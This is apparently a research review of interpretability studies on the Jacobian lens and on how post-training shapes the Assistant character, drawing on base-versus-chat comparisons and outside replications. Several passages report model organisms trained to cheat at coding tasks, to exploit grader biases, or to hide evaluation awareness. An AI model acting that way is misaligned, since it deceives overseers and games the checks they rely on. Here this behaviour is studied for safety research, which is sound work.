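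The base model can serve as a baseline for testing whether the activations predict a later word better than the text does. Reaction words such as "sorry" rank low in its early readout, so the user's text alone does not make them prominent in every capable model. But the base model still wrote similar replies, so a model can write such a reply without those words being prominent on the user's words.

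The comparison includes no causal experiment that tests whether the post-trained model nevertheless relies on them. Such an experiment would have to swap "unsafe" for "safe" on the user's message only, without intervening on the reply's activations, and check whether the model still warns about the 8000 mg. It may well do so, since it can attend to the dose again when it starts to answer. Changing a decodable rhyme at the line break likewise had almost no effect in some large models.

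The model could report words that the team implanted in the user's turn, which is evidence that a reply can draw on words represented there. Even without an implant, "elephant" ranked high at a comma in the user's message. It was also the most likely next word when the team began Sonnet's reply with a claim to have detected a thought.

The team also identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best carry J-lens vectors from one position to another without mixing them up. Switching these heads off cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The selected heads are therefore a plausible route from the user's message to the reply. However, the reports answered a question about implanted thoughts, and the same route may matter less for an expression of sympathy. The team also did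 not repeat the experiment on the base model, so it does not show that post-training created the route.

### Comparing two models with one method

Part of the difference between the models may come from the format of the prompts. For a base model, the user and the Assistant are two speakers in a transcript, and until the label "Assistant" appears, the user might keep writing or someone else might answer. For the post-trained model, a reply from the Assistant reliably comes next, so preparing that reply is more useful, even if both models are equally able to do so.

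The base model gave similar replies, so it could follow the format once the Assistant's turn had begun, but the replies don't show what it predicted before then. Putting several complete exchanges before each prompt would give the base model examples of who speaks next. If its readouts on the user's words then contained "sorry", the original difference would partly reflect uncertainty about the format.

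One could also test the post-trained model on text outside a chat, such as a short story about a person who takes 8000 mg of Tylenol. If the J-lens still shows "unsafe", the word does not depend on the user's turn, and post-training may have made the model more sensitive to danger in any text. If the word appears only in a chat, that would support the idea that the model is preparing to respond.

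It is also uncertain whether "unsafe" rises in the readout because post-training changed the activation or because it changed the word's J-lens vector. The vector could change if the later layers became more likely to turn a given signal into warnings.

The paper says that the team applied the lens "identically to both" models, and elsewhere that the matrix needs computing once per model. This suggests that each model had its own lens, but the paper never says so. If the team instead used the post-trained model's lens on the base model, it might have missed some of the base model's words because post-training had changed their directions. A large mismatch seems unlikely, because the lens returned sensible words for the base model and detected the reactions during its replies.

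A wrong lens can still return sensible words, though. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four wrong attempts, all of which "returned plausible numbers". Only a comparison with a published lens exposed the errors. For Claude, the team could check whether the change lies in the activations or the lens by reading both models' activations with both lenses. If "unsafe" rose in the post-trained model's activations under either lens, the change would lie in the activations.

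### Which stage of training adds the words

Post-training has several stages, and comparing the base model with the finished one cannot show which stage brought the Assistant's reactions into the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues did examine stages separately in a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to misbehave. The model was first trained on invented documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks. Reinforcement learning on such tasks then taught it to cheat, and safety training later removed part of the bad behaviour. The baseline was a fourth version, trained without the documents or any reinforcement learning.

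The researchers gave all four versions 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" among the top ten words in the readout at the start of the reply. One request was for a program that checks credit-card numbers. When the reply began with "I", the baseline's readout at that word contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The other three versions' readouts contained mostly words about deception.

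These words were already common after training on the documents alone. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks made them more common, and safety training reduced them without removing them. So text that describes a behaviour can change the readouts before the model receives any reward for its replies. The Assistant's reactions in ordinary Claude models could also come from text, such as example conversations, rather than from reinforcement learning. But this experiment examined only the start of the reply, and only for one unusual kind of training. To find out whether the same is true of readouts on the user's words, the team would need to track "sorry" and "unsafe" through the stages of normal post-training.

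Marks and colleagues had trained a second model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers. In this model, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of replies, even when the question was unrelated, such as a multiplication. The words never appeared in a baseline model, and the logit lens did not show them in either case where the J-lens did. The readout here seems to contain something that training has attached to the Assistant in general, rather than a reaction to the message or a word that will come later in the reply.

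Unlike these comparisons, the experiment with counterfactual reflection training removes the new words to see what changes. One could test the Assistant's reactions in the same way, although the experiment started from a post-trained Haiku, not a base model.

### Does the base model have a point of view?

Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space already exists in the base model but does not appear to favour any particular point of view, and that post-training adds the Assistant's perspective. They conclude from the comparison that this kind of workspace can exist without anything resembling a self.

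The first part has reasonable support. Even without post-training, the base model's readouts contain meaningful words in the middle layers, including reactions during its replies, conflict words after false statements and concepts it was told not to think about. The paper also makes the stronger claim that the J-space is "load-bearing" in the base model, meaning that the model's computation depends on it. Supporting that claim would require swaps or removals, but the experiments the paper describes on the base model only read activations. Maar and colleagues steered the rhymes of several base models, so base models can use representations of later words, but that work did not involve the J-space.

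The main evidence for the claim about viewpoint is that the Assistant's reactions are weak or missing on the user's words. This shows that the base model does not favour the Assistant's viewpoint, but the team would have had to look for other viewpoints to show that it favours none. "Pain" and "feels" suggest that the base model represents the user while the user is speaking. It might adopt the viewpoint of whoever is writing at the moment, as its training would encourage, or it might lean towards that of a narrator or an implied author. The team acknowledges in a footnote that a base model could have a self of its own, but finds it hard to imagine how one would appear in the J-space.

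A fairer test would use dialogues between many kinds of speaker, such as a patient and a doctor or a pupil and a teacher, and measure how strongly the listener's reactions appear while the other person is speaking. If these reactions were equally strong for all listeners in the base model but stronger for the Assistant in the post-trained model, that would be direct evidence that post-training gives the Assistant a privileged viewpoint. The test would also connect the result to studies of personas and emotions, some of which find that models represent the Assistant much as they represent other characters.

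Any such measurement would still cover only what the lens can find. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that the J-space is meant to approximate the model's cognitive space but is not the same thing. A viewpoint could be present in the much larger part of the activation outside the J-space.

The authors also say that, "loosely speaking", the Assistant's perspective takes over more and more of the workspace's capacity. They measured how many J-lens vectors are active at a time, but did not compare the Assistant's share of that capacity before and after post-training. Another experiment suggests that the takeover is far from complete. When they removed the strongest J-lens vectors from the earlier workspace layers, several Claude models used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both their own experience and a person opening a letter after years without hearing from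 the sender. The authors suggest that the J-space is only weakly tied to the Assistant's perspective, even in fully post-trained models.

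## Other measurements of what post-training changes

In the J-lens comparison, post-training seemed to set the Assistant apart from other characters, because the Assistant's reactions appeared on the user's words before it had written anything. Studies with other methods mostly find that models represent the Assistant in the same way as other characters. These findings can both be true, because most of the other studies measure activations during the Assistant's own replies or examine only a finished chat model, and none tests whether post-training makes the Assistant's reactions appear on the user's words.

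### The Assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Assistant Axis* where the Assistant falls among all the characters a model can play. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. Have the model play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and answer 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role.
2. Have another language model sort the replies into those that fully take on the role, those that take it on partly but still identify as an AI, and those that don't take it on.
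3. Discard the last group and average the middle-layer activations over the remaining replies, with separate averages for full and partial role-play.
4. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these averages differ most.

The first direction was almost the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lay towards one end, and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The team then placed the model's ordinary replies, which it gives as the Assistant, on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles in each direction. The Assistant was extreme on the first direction, where its replies were 0.03 from one end, but not on the next nine, where they were between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

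For further experiments, the team defined an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the average of all fully played roles from the average of ordinary replies:

$$a=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}.$$

In the middle layer, this vector has a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first direction.

The method may exaggerate how important closeness to the Assistant is. Many roles contribute two averages, one from replies in which the model still called itself an AI and one from replies in which it didn't. This adds variation of the kind that the first direction picks up. A second run with 240 character traits instead of roles gave a similar first direction, but it used the same procedure.

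In simulated conversations, the models also stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away quite easily when the user talked about emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message predicted where the next reply fell on the axis ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). So the model seems to settle on a character again with each message, and post-training makes the Assistant the likely choice but not the only one.

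### Speaker and listener

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same activation directions for every character's emotions or has special ones for the Assistant's. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged the activations for each emotion. They then subtracted the mean over all emotions from each average and removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

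To separate the two speakers' emotions, researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and gave each speaker an emotion at random. From these dialogues, they computed four sets of directions, two for each speaker, covering their emotions during their own turns and during the other's turns.

The direction for a given emotion in the speaker was very similar whether the human or the Assistant was speaking. The directions for the listener's emotions were also similar, whichever of the two was listening. But the speaker's and listener's directions were nearly orthogonal. The team found the same pattern when it replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names. The model therefore seems to distinguish the speaker from the listener and to have no special set of directions for the Assistant.

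This offers another possible explanation for why words like "sorry" appear on the user's message. If the model represents the listener's state in any dialogue, it might represent the Assistant's reactions while the user is speaking, just as it might represent a doctor's reactions while a patient is speaking. The study does not show that this happens. In a long dialogue, the Assistant's emotion on the user's turn may carry over from its own previous turn instead of anticipating its next one. Similar directions can also have very different strengths, so the model could still represent the Assistant's emotions more strongly than those of other listeners.

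A smaller experiment suggests that most emotional preparation for the reply happens late. The team wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differed from the mood they expected in the reply, such as one from a cheerful user who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Emotions measured at the colon after "Assistant" correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for emotions measured at the end of the user's message. However, the directions used here came from the stories and resemble the speaker's directions more than the listener's, so the measurement could have missed a reaction stored in the listener's format. Some assessment of the situation appears earlier, since "terrified" rose on the user's own words when a cheerful user reported the Tylenol overdose.

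### Two formats for the same fact

A model can thus represent information about one character along different directions, depending on whose turn it is. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result for facts about characters and also tests which format the model can use.

They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight people in turn. Each description took four sentences and implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty, without naming it. At every full stop, a probe had to predict the traits of all the people described so far. An ordinary probe would have had to use the same direction for a trait everywhere, so they built one with four classifiers, or "slots", and let it choose between them. For an activation $h$ and a person $e$, it computes

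$$p_e=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\alpha_{e,k}\,W_k^{\top}h\Big),\qquad \alpha_e=\mathrm{softmax}(R_e^{\top}h).$$

Here $W_k$ are the weights of slot $k$, and $R_e$ determines how much the probe relies on each slot for person $e$. Training fits both at the same time, without specifying what the slots are for.

One slot specialised in the person being described and another in the previous person. The correlation between the two slots' weights was only 0.11. So in a list that describes George and then Mark, the activations on Mark's description also contain George's trait, but in a different format.

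The format determines what the model can do with the fact. Both slots help it detect that two neighbours in the list have opposite traits, and the previous person's slot helps it identify who came after George. But to answer whether anyone in the list is patient, the model uses only the first slot. It attends to the sentences about the patient person and does not use the copy on the next person's description, although a probe can read the trait there.

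The two slots also appeared when the user and the Assistant took turns describing people. A third slot seemed to hold people whom the current speaker had described earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the Assistant. Neither had a fixed slot, even when they described themselves. The only asymmetry was that the user's information remained readable for longer.

On this evidence, the Assistant has no format of its own, but the experiment could not have found the effect that the J-lens showed, because the probe only learned to predict traits that the text had already described, whereas the Assistant's reactions on the user's words concern a reply that doesn't exist yet. The test of use is still relevant to those reactions, because even if "unsafe" is readable on the user's message, the model may be able to use it for only some purposes.

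### The same directions before and after post-training

If post-training builds the Assistant from characters the base model already had, directions found in a chat model should also work in its base model. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, the researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the replies that the chat version had written in its various roles, and repeated the analysis on the base version's activations. The main directions were nearly identical to the chat version's. But a ghost's reply is worded differently from a consultant's, so any model that understands the text should separate them. The result shows that the base model can recognise the characters, but it is weaker evidence about which one the model would play.

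In a second, causal test, they steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding the Assistant Axis from chat models to their activations. The models completed each opening, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. With more steering towards the Assistant, the speaker was more often a therapist, a consultant or someone else in a supportive profession, and less often a person with a religious or spiritual purpose. Friendly and helpful traits also became more common. They conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in pretraining, and that associations such as being an AI were added later.

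This seems right for the direction as a whole, but parts of the axis may depend on how developers trained a particular model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed separate axes for some thirty languages. The axes for the 29 languages other than Chinese had an average cosine similarity of 0.785 with each other, but only 0.509 with the Chinese axis. One explanation the paper offers is that Qwen3 models decline or give false answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese, so the Chinese Assistant is partly a rule-following character, which training would have added. But Chinese text might also contain different helpful characters to begin with, and comparing the chat models' axes cannot separate the two causes.

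Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by measuring both models' activations along the same emotion directions. They took the measurements at the colon after "Assistant", on neutral questions and on emotionally difficult prompts. The two models' measurements correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. Post-training raised activation for restrained emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered it for expressive ones such as "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". These changes were similar for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90.

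One would expect a uniform change if post-training moved the Assistant to a new point in a space of characters that the base model already had. But the prompt format could also shift the activations by the same amount on every prompt, since "Assistant:" may not cue the base model to reply. The comparison also assumes that each direction keeps its meaning through post-training. The team supports this assumption with earlier findings but did not test it separately here.

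The base model's replies show that it had already learned a lot about the Assistant. When asked about being retired by its developer, it called itself "an AI assistant created by Anthropic" and said it would accept the decision. The post-trained model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". A recent base model was probably trained on many conversations with AI assistants and descriptions of them, so this character may already exist before post-training.

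All of these comparisons test directions for concepts the researchers chose beforehand. A crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned jointly from the activations of two models, allows a broader search. If a feature has a strong direction in the chat model and almost none in the base model, post-training may have added it. This would still need checking, because the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can remove a weak feature from one model's side and make it look new in the other.

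Results from one family of models may not hold for another. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) measured how strongly names evoke concepts inside matched base and post-trained models, and how this depends on whether the tokenizer supports a name well or poorly. The gaps between names were small and stable in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the largest gap in the base model concerned clinical assessments, and post-training shifted the emphasis to fellowships. In Gemma-3-4B, the layer with the best readout was layer 2 in the base model and layer 25 in the post-trained model. Comparing models at one fixed layer could therefore make a change of depth look like a change of content.

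### What a base model can already write

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) provides behavioural evidence that much of what post-training seems to add is already available in the base model. It reports that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's reply can bring its reasoning performance close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. On safety-related requests, starting the reply with a blank line and "Okay" made the base model refuse more selectively than starting it with "Okay" and a comma, which brought it closer to its post-trained versions.

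Because of the attention mask, the base model processes the question identically whether or not the two tokens follow it. If the tokens are enough to raise its performance, the improvement does not require processing the question differently. Post-training may still make the Assistant's reactions appear earlier, during the user's message, but at least on these reasoning tasks, the model can do nearly as well without that change.

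Word counts give weaker support for the same idea. On prompts that invite introspection, the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B used "experience" in 35% of replies, compared with 15% for the base version, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026). "Understanding" rose from 16% to 34%. The paper interprets this as post-training amplifying an existing way of speaking rather than creating one. But "philosophy", "reality", "existence" and "meaning" rose from below the noise level of about 9% to between 25% and 34%, so their use could have been either amplified or newly created. Part of the difference between the models may also come from the prompt format, because the base model produced gibberish in chat format and was given plain text instead.

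If post-training makes a model represent the Assistant by default, the model might also become worse at predicting other people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters answer survey questions as people would. It compared the models' answer probabilities with real responses using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The base models had smaller errors than their post-trained counterparts at every size, even at 14B, where the base model's performance had fallen to about the level of giving every answer equal probability.

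This is the closest these studies come to measuring whether a post-trained model gets worse at predicting what a user writes. The measure is still indirect because it uses survey answers rather than chat messages, and the post-trained models had to give those answers in their own turn, as survey participants. The prompts also differed. The base model's prompt ended just before the letter of an answer, while the post-trained model had a system prompt describing its role.

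### Deception words at four stages of training

The four versions of the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to cheat provide some evidence on when a new character appears in the activations. Words related to deception were already in the readouts after training on documents alone. They became more common after reinforcement learning, then less common after safety training.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compared readings of the activations at different positions. The deception words were most common when the researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. They were less common on average over the first 20 tokens of replies that the model wrote freely. The paper suggests that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity. The difference could also arise because "I" comes before any of the reply's content,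 while the first 20 tokens of a freely written reply may include code or explanations that fill the readout with other words. Reading the lens at "I" when another character is speaking would help to separate these explanations.

The deception words did not depend on an opportunity to cheat. They appeared both on the 20 prompts that showed the model a test its code had to pass and on the other 20, which only asked for a program for the user's own system. On prompts unrelated to programming, they appeared in none of the four versions. So training seems to have linked deception to the Assistant as a programmer, not to the Assistant in every situation.

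The training text of base models describes many dishonest programmers, and the documents may have made such a character more likely to answer programming requests, which would fit a process of selection. A simpler explanation is that the documents linked programming tasks with words about cheating. Reinforcement learning provides some evidence against a mere link between words, because the model started to cheat at the same time as its deception words became more common. After safety training, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but not when it worked on programming tasks as an agent, which shows that the readouts and the behaviour do not always match.

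### Selecting a character or changing the perspective

There are two broad accounts of what post-training does to the Assistant. In the first, post-training selects a character the base model could already play and makes that character more likely and more consistent. In the second, it changes the default perspective in the model's activations, so that the model processes a message from the Assistant's point of view even while someone else is speaking.

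Shared directions support the first account but do not count against the second. A base model may have directions for worry and sympathy and still use them mainly for the person who is speaking. The accounts disagree about when the model uses the Assistant's perspective:

| Test | If post-training selects a character | If it changes the default perspective |
|---|---|---|
| The base model first sees several exchanges with the Assistant | The Assistant's reactions appear on the user's words | They remain weak there |
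| The post-trained model plays a demon | The demon's reactions appear on the user's words | The Assistant's reactions appear there as well |
| Two other people talk to each other | Only the listener's reactions appear | The Assistant's reactions appear too |
| The post-trained model predicts the user's next words | It does about as well as the base model | It does worse |

The survey results weakly favour the second account in the last row. Selection could also explain them, since strengthening one character in the model's own turns would make the model worse at imitating others there. During role-play, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" at the start of the reply suggest that the Assistant's view persists alongside the character's. This also favours the second account, unless the words only describe the character. No one has reported the tests in the first three rows for readouts on the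 user's words.

Selection is the better-supported account of what the model writes and of the directions it uses. Directions from chat models have sensible effects in base models, a base Claude already describes itself as an assistant, and two tokens can recover much of the benefit of reinforcement learning in reasoning. Almost all the evidence for a change of perspective comes from the J-lens comparison by Gurnee and colleagues. Selection could explain that result too, if the post-trained model prepares its reaction early only because it is more certain that the Assistant will speak next.

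The two accounts may also describe parts of the same change. The base model could have a general way of representing the listener's state, as the emotion study suggests, and post-training could make the model use it for the Assistant's reactions more strongly or more often. One could check this by applying the listener directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found to the first message of a conversation, where they could not pick up an emotion left over from an earlier Assistant turn. If the listener's worry about an overdose were equally strong in the base and the post-trained model, the reaction would have been there before post-training, in a form that the J-lens missed.

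## Independent replications and outside assessments

Researchers outside Anthropic have fitted the J-lens to open models and reproduced some of the company's results. They have had more success reading hidden words than showing that the model uses them. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the comparison of base and post-trained readouts on the user's words.

### Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

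Anthropic invited three commentaries on the J-lens paper and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two researchers he mentors worked from an advance draft of the paper and repeated several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

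They fitted the lens on only 25 passages of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens of each because their activations are unusually large. The commentary presents most results as charts and written judgments.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think of a concept | Moderate success |
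| Distinct bands of layers | Present, but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Hidden words in translation | Reproduced for readouts and swaps |
| Hidden words behind misspellings | Reproduced |
| Associations | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Two-step questions | Swaps of the hidden word worked, but swaps of the answer worked better |
| Arithmetic and couplets | Not reproduced |

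The result for two-step questions matters most for interpreting swaps. Nanda points out that the direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for capital cities. Swapping "France" for another country would then push the model straight towards a new capital, without any second step. He rejects this explanation for Claude, where swaps of the hidden word took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. In Qwen, swapping the answer was always at least as effective as swapping the hidden word, so this explanation remains possible. He suspects that his team's questions were too easy.

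Nanda also finds Anthropic's arithmetic result persuasive, partly because the authors repeated it with vectors built from average differences in activations instead of the J-lens. The swaps worked in the same bands of layers. He says experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities may explain his own team's failure on arithmetic, and he gives the same two explanations for couplets.

For couplets, model size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Yan, Ding and colleagues found hidden rhyme words in the J-lens readouts of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The position where the team intervened may matter more. Ma and Rui could change the rhyme in Qwen3 models by intervening at the last word of the first line but hardly ever at the line break, so a J-lens swap at the line break would probably fail too.

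### Working memory or words to say later

Nanda thinks the J-lens gives an imperfect view of a working memory in which the model keeps intermediate results. His example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves many facts about the man, including basketball and Chicago, before it reaches the words "plays the sport of". Some of these facts may be needed later, so it helps to store them in a form that many later computations can read.

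One of those computations is saying the word, so a lens built from effects on output can find the stored facts. But on this account, "basketball" at "Jordan" is a word the model could say later but has no plan to say. Yan, Ding and colleagues describe the same readout as an expectation over anticipated outputs. The two descriptions are compatible for "basketball", but they differ for a fact that the model uses and is unlikely ever to mention. We would expect such a fact to matter only under the working-memory account, and the lens might well miss it.

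Nanda does accept planning in particular cases. He takes the change from "coming fight" to "morning light" in Claude as evidence that the model first represents the rhyme and then works out which word should precede it. He is also impressed by a prompt where the model must work out whether the mood is happy or sad, then whether to repeat or switch an earlier choice, and finally whether to answer A or B. The model already represents the decision to repeat or switch at the full stop that ends the user's message, and changing that representation changes the answer.

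That prompt is relevant to what a chat model prepares while it is still processing the user's text, because a representation at the end of the user's turn affects the reply. Nobody has shown this for "sorry" or "unsafe". However, the representation appears at the last moment before the reply, and the result doesn't show whether a base model would do the same.

Nanda gives no view on the comparison of base and post-trained models, but he warns that training a model for a narrow purpose can make it represent that purpose all the time. This could explain why "reward" and "bias" appeared before unrelated replies in the model trained to exploit its graders. If so, their appearance is weak evidence of what ordinary post-training does.

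### Chinese words for "what does this mean"

Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, so the J-lens can show more complex ideas than it can with English words. Nanda's team noticed four such tokens, three meaning roughly "what does it mean" and one meaning "this sentence". They appeared on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues, puns and the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". Shortly afterwards, "song" or "poem" appeared in the readout. The four tokens were much less common when the prompt made the genre clear.

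The team calls them "interpretative meta-tokens" and suggests that they indicate a procedure the model is running rather than a word it will write. To test this, they steered against the tokens on six prompts, with 50 continuations each. Qwen then recognised puns, requests for wordplay and verse less often. In one example, Qwen normally followed the line "We name the river, though it never stays," with a line ending in "days", but under steering it ended the next line in "eyes".

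The evidence is preliminary, as Nanda says. Removing the tokens' directions and steering at a single position each had little effect, so the model may not depend on those directions much in normal use. The lens may instead be showing a likely continuation of the text. People asking about a puzzling phrase in Chinese often write the phrase and then "what does it mean", and Qwen may have learned this pattern from pages where people ask such questions.

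The follow-up, *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, defines meta-tokens loosely. A meta-token must give non-obvious evidence of the kind of processing under way and correspond to some causal concept, but its own direction need not have any effect. This definition makes sense for generating hypotheses, but under it, finding a meta-token is not yet evidence about what the model is doing.

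### Hidden steps in smaller models

*JLence*, a reproduction that runs on a single Apple computer, covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Its developer worked from a blog post about the method instead of the paper, so most of the numbers the project aims to match come from the post, not from Anthropic. The developer reports that five of six findings held.

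One test used a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first from layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" close behind. The J-lens can therefore find the answer earlier, but the prompt is a poor test of a hidden step because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the model could link the two without using the country. "Paris" is also the next word of the output. The spider prompt in *J-Space* is better in this respect because the model answers with a number. The Eiffel Tower test used a pretrained Gemma with a ready-made lens and no interventions, so it supports only the claim that a base model's readouts can contain hidden steps.

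*JLence*'s developer did intervene, swapping "France" for "China". The answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to Chinese or Asian ones. Qwen2.5-7B assigned "Europe" a probability of 0.88 before the swap and "Asia" a probability of 0.90 after it.

As a control, the developer applied the same swap to a question about Germany, whose answer should not have changed. It barely changed in Qwen2.5-7B, where "Beijing" got a probability of about 0.005. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and in Gemma 2 9B the answer changed from "Berlin" to "Beijing", with a probability of 0.72. The swap there replaced something like "European country" rather than France. The largest of the three models failed the control most clearly, so size does not explain this.

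*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports similar evidence for models that take images. Researchers showed a model the Canadian flag and asked for the administrative division that contains the country's capital. Changing only the components related to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The researchers had excluded words for the final answer when choosing the components, so they are less likely to have inserted the answer directly. The same kind of intervention failed on a question about an airport code, which needs a longer chain of facts.

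### Routine tasks that should have survived

Anthropic's claim that routine tasks bypass the J-space has replicated least well. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named the wrong language but kept writing Spanish. In the *JLence* experiments, the models also named the wrong language, but switched to writing French. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of the continuation that matched the original fell from 100% to 24%.

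Removing J-space directions did not single out reasoning either:

| What the developer removed from Gemma 2 9B | Loss on multi-step reasoning | Loss on routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 directions from the J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| 40 random directions | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The developer concludes that small models use these directions for everything and that a separation appears only in much larger ones. Differences in method could also explain the result. Gurnee and colleagues made the language swap only at the tokens of the question. The description of *JLence* mentions no such restriction, and a swap throughout the passage would probably change the continuation. The removal in the table also used one fixed set of directions, while Anthropic chose the strongest ones at every position. Removing 40 random directions out of 3,584 did surprisingly large damage, so the measurements may be noisy.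 But a second version of the removal, which chose directions for each input, also failed to separate reasoning from routine tasks in the Qwen models.

Tests on larger open models could settle whether scale is the reason, and the compute needed to fit a lens is no longer the obstacle. Nanda's group fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end processors, using four passages. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a lens for a DeepSeek model of about 280 billion parameters.

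### When the lens finds nothing

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* covers GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers of the smaller model and in 22 of the 23 layers of the larger one. The J-lens was also worse at this in Claude, so its failure to predict later words is more relevant.

The author, a self-described beginner, checked the code carefully and refitted the lens on five times as much text, but the outcome didn't change. One modified lens seemed to perform better in 7 of 11 layers, but it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas. Common tokens score well on such tests whatever the activation contains.

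The post also argues that the problem is worse in larger models, but its numbers don't support this. For words one to five tokens ahead, the J-lens was behind by about 8 to 9 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability) in the smaller model and by 5 to 7.3 in the larger. The larger model's gap grew with distance but was smaller at every distance than the other model's. The experiment also didn't test for hidden words, the task where the J-lens did best in Claude.

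*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, sorts such failures into three kinds: the model cannot do the task, the lens decodes too little of what is there, or the lens could not detect the content even in principle. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, is an example of the first. The correct language was always among the top five words when the task required it, but the model did poorly on the tasks even without an intervention (28% and 44% correct), so a failed swap there is weak evidence about whether the model has a workspace.

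The third kind matters for base models, whose readouts on the user's words lacked "unsafe". The standard J-lens misses content that rarely affects what the model says in any text, which might include a base model's assessment of danger. But it can show a word that has no effect on the current output, as it showed "Spanish" when Claude merely continued a passage. The looped-transformer study therefore slightly overstates the limitation when it describes the lens as blind to anything that is not currently influencing the output.

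Other researchers are trying to improve the lens's readouts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* criticises the averaging over all positions, because some positions function very differently from others and have noisy Jacobians. This criticism fits the finding by Yan, Ding and colleagues that readouts improved when they kept only the largest effects. The R-lens changes how the derivatives are computed without changing the model's outputs, and its developers report cleaner readouts in early layers.

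### Forecasting what a model will write

A stricter test of whether the J-lens shows words a model might say later is to use it to predict an output before the model writes it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports such a test on a model organism, a model trained to show a behaviour that researchers want to study. The model writes a particular marker in some of its outputs. The researchers read the J-lens at the header that opens the Assistant's turn to try to predict whether the marker would follow, and scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

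| Prompts | Anthropic's readout | Extended word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With Anthropic's readout, the forecasts were barely better than chance on most prompts. Forecasts using the longer word list were much better on the same activations, so the result depends heavily on which words the researchers count. For the first two sets of prompts, prediction improved once the model had started its response, which suggests that some of the information was absent or unreadable before then.

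These figures support Nanda's cautious view of the lens as a tool for safety testing. He expects it to be good at suggesting hypotheses but poor at confirming them, and asks for data on false alarms. If the lens showed words about being tested, he would raise by a "moderate amount" his estimate that the model had noticed the test. He is less convinced by the experiments in which removing such words changed Claude's behaviour, because the removal may just have stopped the model from writing them.

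### Self-monitoring and the Assistant's viewpoint

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory of the global workspace in the brain. They distinguish the availability of information for many uses from self-monitoring, in which a system represents its own knowledge and errors. They interpret the post-training result to mean that the base model has information available for many uses but does not seem to monitor itself, and they call this contrast "one of the most arresting results in the paper".

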